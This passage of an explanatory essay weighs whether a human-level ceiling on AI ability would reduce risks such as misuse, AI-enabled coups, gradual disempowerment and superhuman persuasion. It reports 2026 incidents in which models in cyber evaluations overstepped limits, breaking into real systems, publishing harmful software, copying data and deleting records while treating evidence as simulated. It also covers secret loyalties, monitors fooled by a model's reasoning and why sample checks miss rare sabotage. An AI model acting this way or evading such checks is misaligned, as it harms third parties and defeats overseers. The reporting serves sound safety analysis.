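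Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. But Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argues in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI's usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them.

A ceiling could make misuse harder to prevent. The most capable models now run on their developers' computers, where the developers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. They can't recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. If the leading models stopped improving, the downloadable ones would eventually catch up, and anyone could then download a model as capable as the best and remove its safeguards.

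### Seizing power without other people's help

Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs many other people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three ways in which a small group could benefit:

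- A head of government or of a company could deploy AI that is openly loyal to him instead of to the law.
- Someone with access to the training process could give AI a secret loyalty, which it would keep when other organisations, including the armed forces, put it to work.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

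A ceiling near human level would do most to weaken the third, because rivals could eventually build AI just as good. It would do little about loyalty, because replacing an organisation's staff only requires AI that can do their jobs. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of some 16 million. Much of that work was reading, listening and keeping files, which a data centre full of human-level AIs could take over. The AIs would not object to the work unless their developer had trained them to.

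Until robots are much better, a coup would still need people for physical tasks such as guarding prisons and occupying television stations. In the near future, this probably makes a sudden coup by a handful of people less likely than a slower one by a leader who already commands some loyal forces and uses AI to do without the rest of the state.

The evidence for this danger is indirect, since nobody has carried out such a coup. The possibility of secret loyalties has some experimental support, because Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is less clear whether anyone could do the same to a leading company's model in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

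In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed at once. A small group that wanted to influence the public through a popular chatbot would presumably try to be more subtle.

### A gradual loss of influence

People could lose influence without anyone planning to seize power. Governments and companies pay attention to people's wishes partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers, for example, can bargain by threatening to strike. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions would need people less as AI took over more of the work, and might slowly stop serving human interests.

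Companies could hand their work over to AI through steps that each look reasonable. A manager gives a task to an AI that does it as well as a person and costs less. Her competitors do the same, and a company that refuses loses business. AI does not have to be better than a skilled human at any stage, so a ceiling at that level would not stop this.

The shift is already under way in AI research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, though people still supervise it. The wider economy had changed much less by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They also cite early evidence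 that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny.

Some of the conditions for people to lose control of their institutions are developing, but none of this shows that they are losing it. Governments that don't depend on their people's work have a mixed record. Many states that live on oil revenue and need few taxes are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Retired people do little paid work in most democracies, yet politicians take great care not to offend them, because they vote. The danger therefore depends a lot on whether people can still enforce their legal rights once nobody needs their labour. If AI also did most of the work of police forces, courts and armies, those rights would depend on whose instructions it followed.

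### The break-ins of 2026

By the end of 2025, nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish. In summer 2026, several companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

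In all four of Anthropic's cases, the company had given Claude a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied its users' data and deleted records.

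Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, it judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they pursued the task recklessly even when it might do harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more readily admitted that it might be doing harm but mostly continued anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its targets were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

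Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing, coordinate with other instances or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate incident that the finding does not cover. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

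These cases look very different from the takeover Karnofsky describes. The models were not trying to gain power, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance working alone for 10 to 34 hours. The models did harm because they were good at breaking into computers and too persistent in trying to finish a task. A ceiling on intelligence would not fix either problem. The damage was small compared with the disasters people worry about, but the same recklessness could do far more harm in an AI that ran a power grid.

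Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

### Abilities that would stay above human level

Some of AI's abilities are already far beyond any person's, and a limit on its general ability would not take them away. Even people who doubt that there will be runaway self-improvement accept this. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), for example, includes the heading "*Narrow* Superintelligence Is Here Today". Chess and mathematics are fairly harmless examples, but persuasion is more worrying because people use it to win elections and commit fraud.

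*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of skilled humans in almost 19,000 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they changed more minds. In typed conversations with members of the public, the debaters shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

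AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by fitting more factual claims into each conversation. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell the difference. So an AI can be a superhuman persuader just by being quick, without understanding people any better than a good debater does, and a ceiling near human level would not make it slower.

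AI's persuasive power has limits, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also has to get people into a conversation about the subject before it can persuade them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how often such conversations arise. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

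| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific proposal, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

After five weeks, the covert chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40 per cent of users never had one. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. So the rarity of the conversations can't fully explain why the covert approach did so little. A passing remark is probably also less persuasive than a sustained argument,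 and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended.

The results make it less likely that a chatbot company could secretly change a country's opinions within a couple of months. They are less reassuring about conversations people have already agreed to have, such as a sales call or a request for a donation. A fraudster needs to convince only a few people, and only until they send the money. Persuasion could also help an AI mislead the people who check its work, since they have to read what it writes.

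### What a ceiling would make easier

People have good reason to hope for a ceiling. If an AI can do nothing that a skilled professional couldn't, then a skilled professional should be able to follow its work. An engineer can check another engineer's bridge, but she might have no way to check a superintelligence's design for a machine that relies on unknown physics.

Checking a small sample can be effective under these conditions. Suppose one in every 100 pieces of an AI's work contains deliberate sabotage that an expert would recognise. If she checks 300 random pieces, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one sabotaged piece. Even checking every piece would not help if she could not recognise the sabotage.

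The method fails when a single rare act can do great damage. If one piece in 100,000 contains sabotage, the same 300 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding any. Anthropic's search for its incidents shows how large the task can be. The company first had Claude help to search about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed a set of records that included the January incident. It later ran a first scan of 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. No group of people could have read all these records, even though a person could have understood any one of them.

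AI can do much of the checking, but a human-level AI can make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

A ceiling would also make a sudden technological lead less likely. Without a ceiling, a company six months ahead might use its better AI to extend its lead until nobody could compete with it. At a ceiling, the leader could not improve further and the others would catch up. A company or country could still use more chips to run more instances than its rivals, but twice as many workers of the same ability are easier to compete with than a weapon nobody else understands. Rivals can also see data centres being built,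 and they usually have years to respond.

A ceiling would also help defenders. If attackers' skill stopped rising, defenders could test their systems against the best attacks AI could produce and repair whatever failed, without starting again every few months when a more capable model appeared. Each repair would last longer, though the work would never be completely finished, because attackers could still run more copies for longer.

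Above all, a ceiling would give institutions time. Courts and regulators often take years to understand a technology, while AI models now become outdated within months. AI companies are still working out how to arrange outside inspections. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has provisions for choosing external reviewers and deciding what access they receive. If AI stayed at the same level for a decade, people could find out which of these arrangements worked and write those into law.

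Some of the people most worried about AI have already welcomed smaller delays. Transformer quotes Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* as saying that adding a few years to his forecast "feels like I just got a better prognosis from my doctor". He has since moved the date 11 months earlier. AI companies have also begun to support deliberate delay. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the new cyber risks, and Anthropic favours a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce, whereas a natural ceiling would hold back every company, including those that refused to sign.

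### If the ceiling belongs to one training method

All these benefits last only as long as the ceiling does, and a ceiling that comes from today's training methods will disappear when somebody finds better methods. Both sides of the dispute over training data expect that AI will need major new methods.

Nobody could be sure how long such a ceiling would hold. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that someone would find a way past it, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10. Those years would be very valuable if people used them well, but a law that takes eight years to pass would probably arrive too late.

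The chance of a breakthrough might also rise over time. Companies would have a huge incentive to find a new method once the old one stopped working, and they could assign millions of automated researchers to the search. Reed doubts that these researchers would be good at this kind of discovery, but the search would not need to succeed often.

A long plateau could make the next advance more abrupt. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year while ability stayed the same, there would be 32 times as many after five years. A new method that ran on existing chips could use all of them almost immediately. By then, businesses and governments would depend on AI much more than they do now, and they might replace the old models with the new ones as a routine update. The plateau would give people more time to prepare, but they would have less time to react once progress resumed.

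Much therefore depends on what people do during the plateau. Better computer security and reliable ways of inspecting AI companies would still be useful after a breakthrough. But a safety method that relied on human experts understanding everything an AI did might stop working then, when the need for it would be greatest.

### How much an uncertain ceiling should reassure

Someone who is fairly confident that AI will stop near human level still has to consider the possibility of being wrong. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in a ceiling. She puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2 per cent if there is one and 15 per cent if there isn't. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works in the same way for any others:

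overall risk = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% = 1.4% + 4.5% = 5.9%.

With no chance of a ceiling, the risk would be 15 per cent. Her confidence in a ceiling lowers it to 5.9 per cent, but that is still almost three times the risk she would face if she were certain of one. About three quarters of the 5.9 per cent comes from the case in which she is wrong. The table shows how the risk changes with her confidence.

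| Confidence in a ceiling | Overall risk | Share from the case without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5% | 88% |
| 70% | 5.9% | 76% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 45% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 7% |

She would have to be more than 88 per cent confident that there is a ceiling before most of the risk came from the world with one. At 70 per cent, halving the risk in the world without a ceiling would reduce the total by 2.25 percentage points, while removing all the risk in the world with a ceiling would reduce it by only 1.4. So it would make sense for her to put a good deal of effort into preparing for superintelligence, even though she thinks it will probably never exist.

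The answer also depends on how safe a world with a ceiling would be. If she thought that misuse, coups and the gradual loss of influence raised the risk in that world from 2 to 10 per cent, her total risk estimate would be 11.5 per cent, most of it from the world with a ceiling. She would then have good reason to worry more about who controls AI than about how intelligent it might become.

A temporary ceiling carries a risk between that of a lasting ceiling and that of no ceiling. Suppose that her 70 per cent splits evenly between a ceiling that will last and one that a new training method will remove, and that the extra time for preparation cuts the risk in the second case from 15 to 8 per cent. The total risk is then 0.35 × 2% + 0.35 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8 per cent.

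The calculation so far leaves out any effect of her confidence on what people do. If many people shared her confidence and stopped preparing for superintelligence, the risk without a ceiling might rise from 15 to 20 per cent. In the original example, the overall risk would then rise from 5.9 to 7.4 per cent, even though the ceiling was as likely as before.
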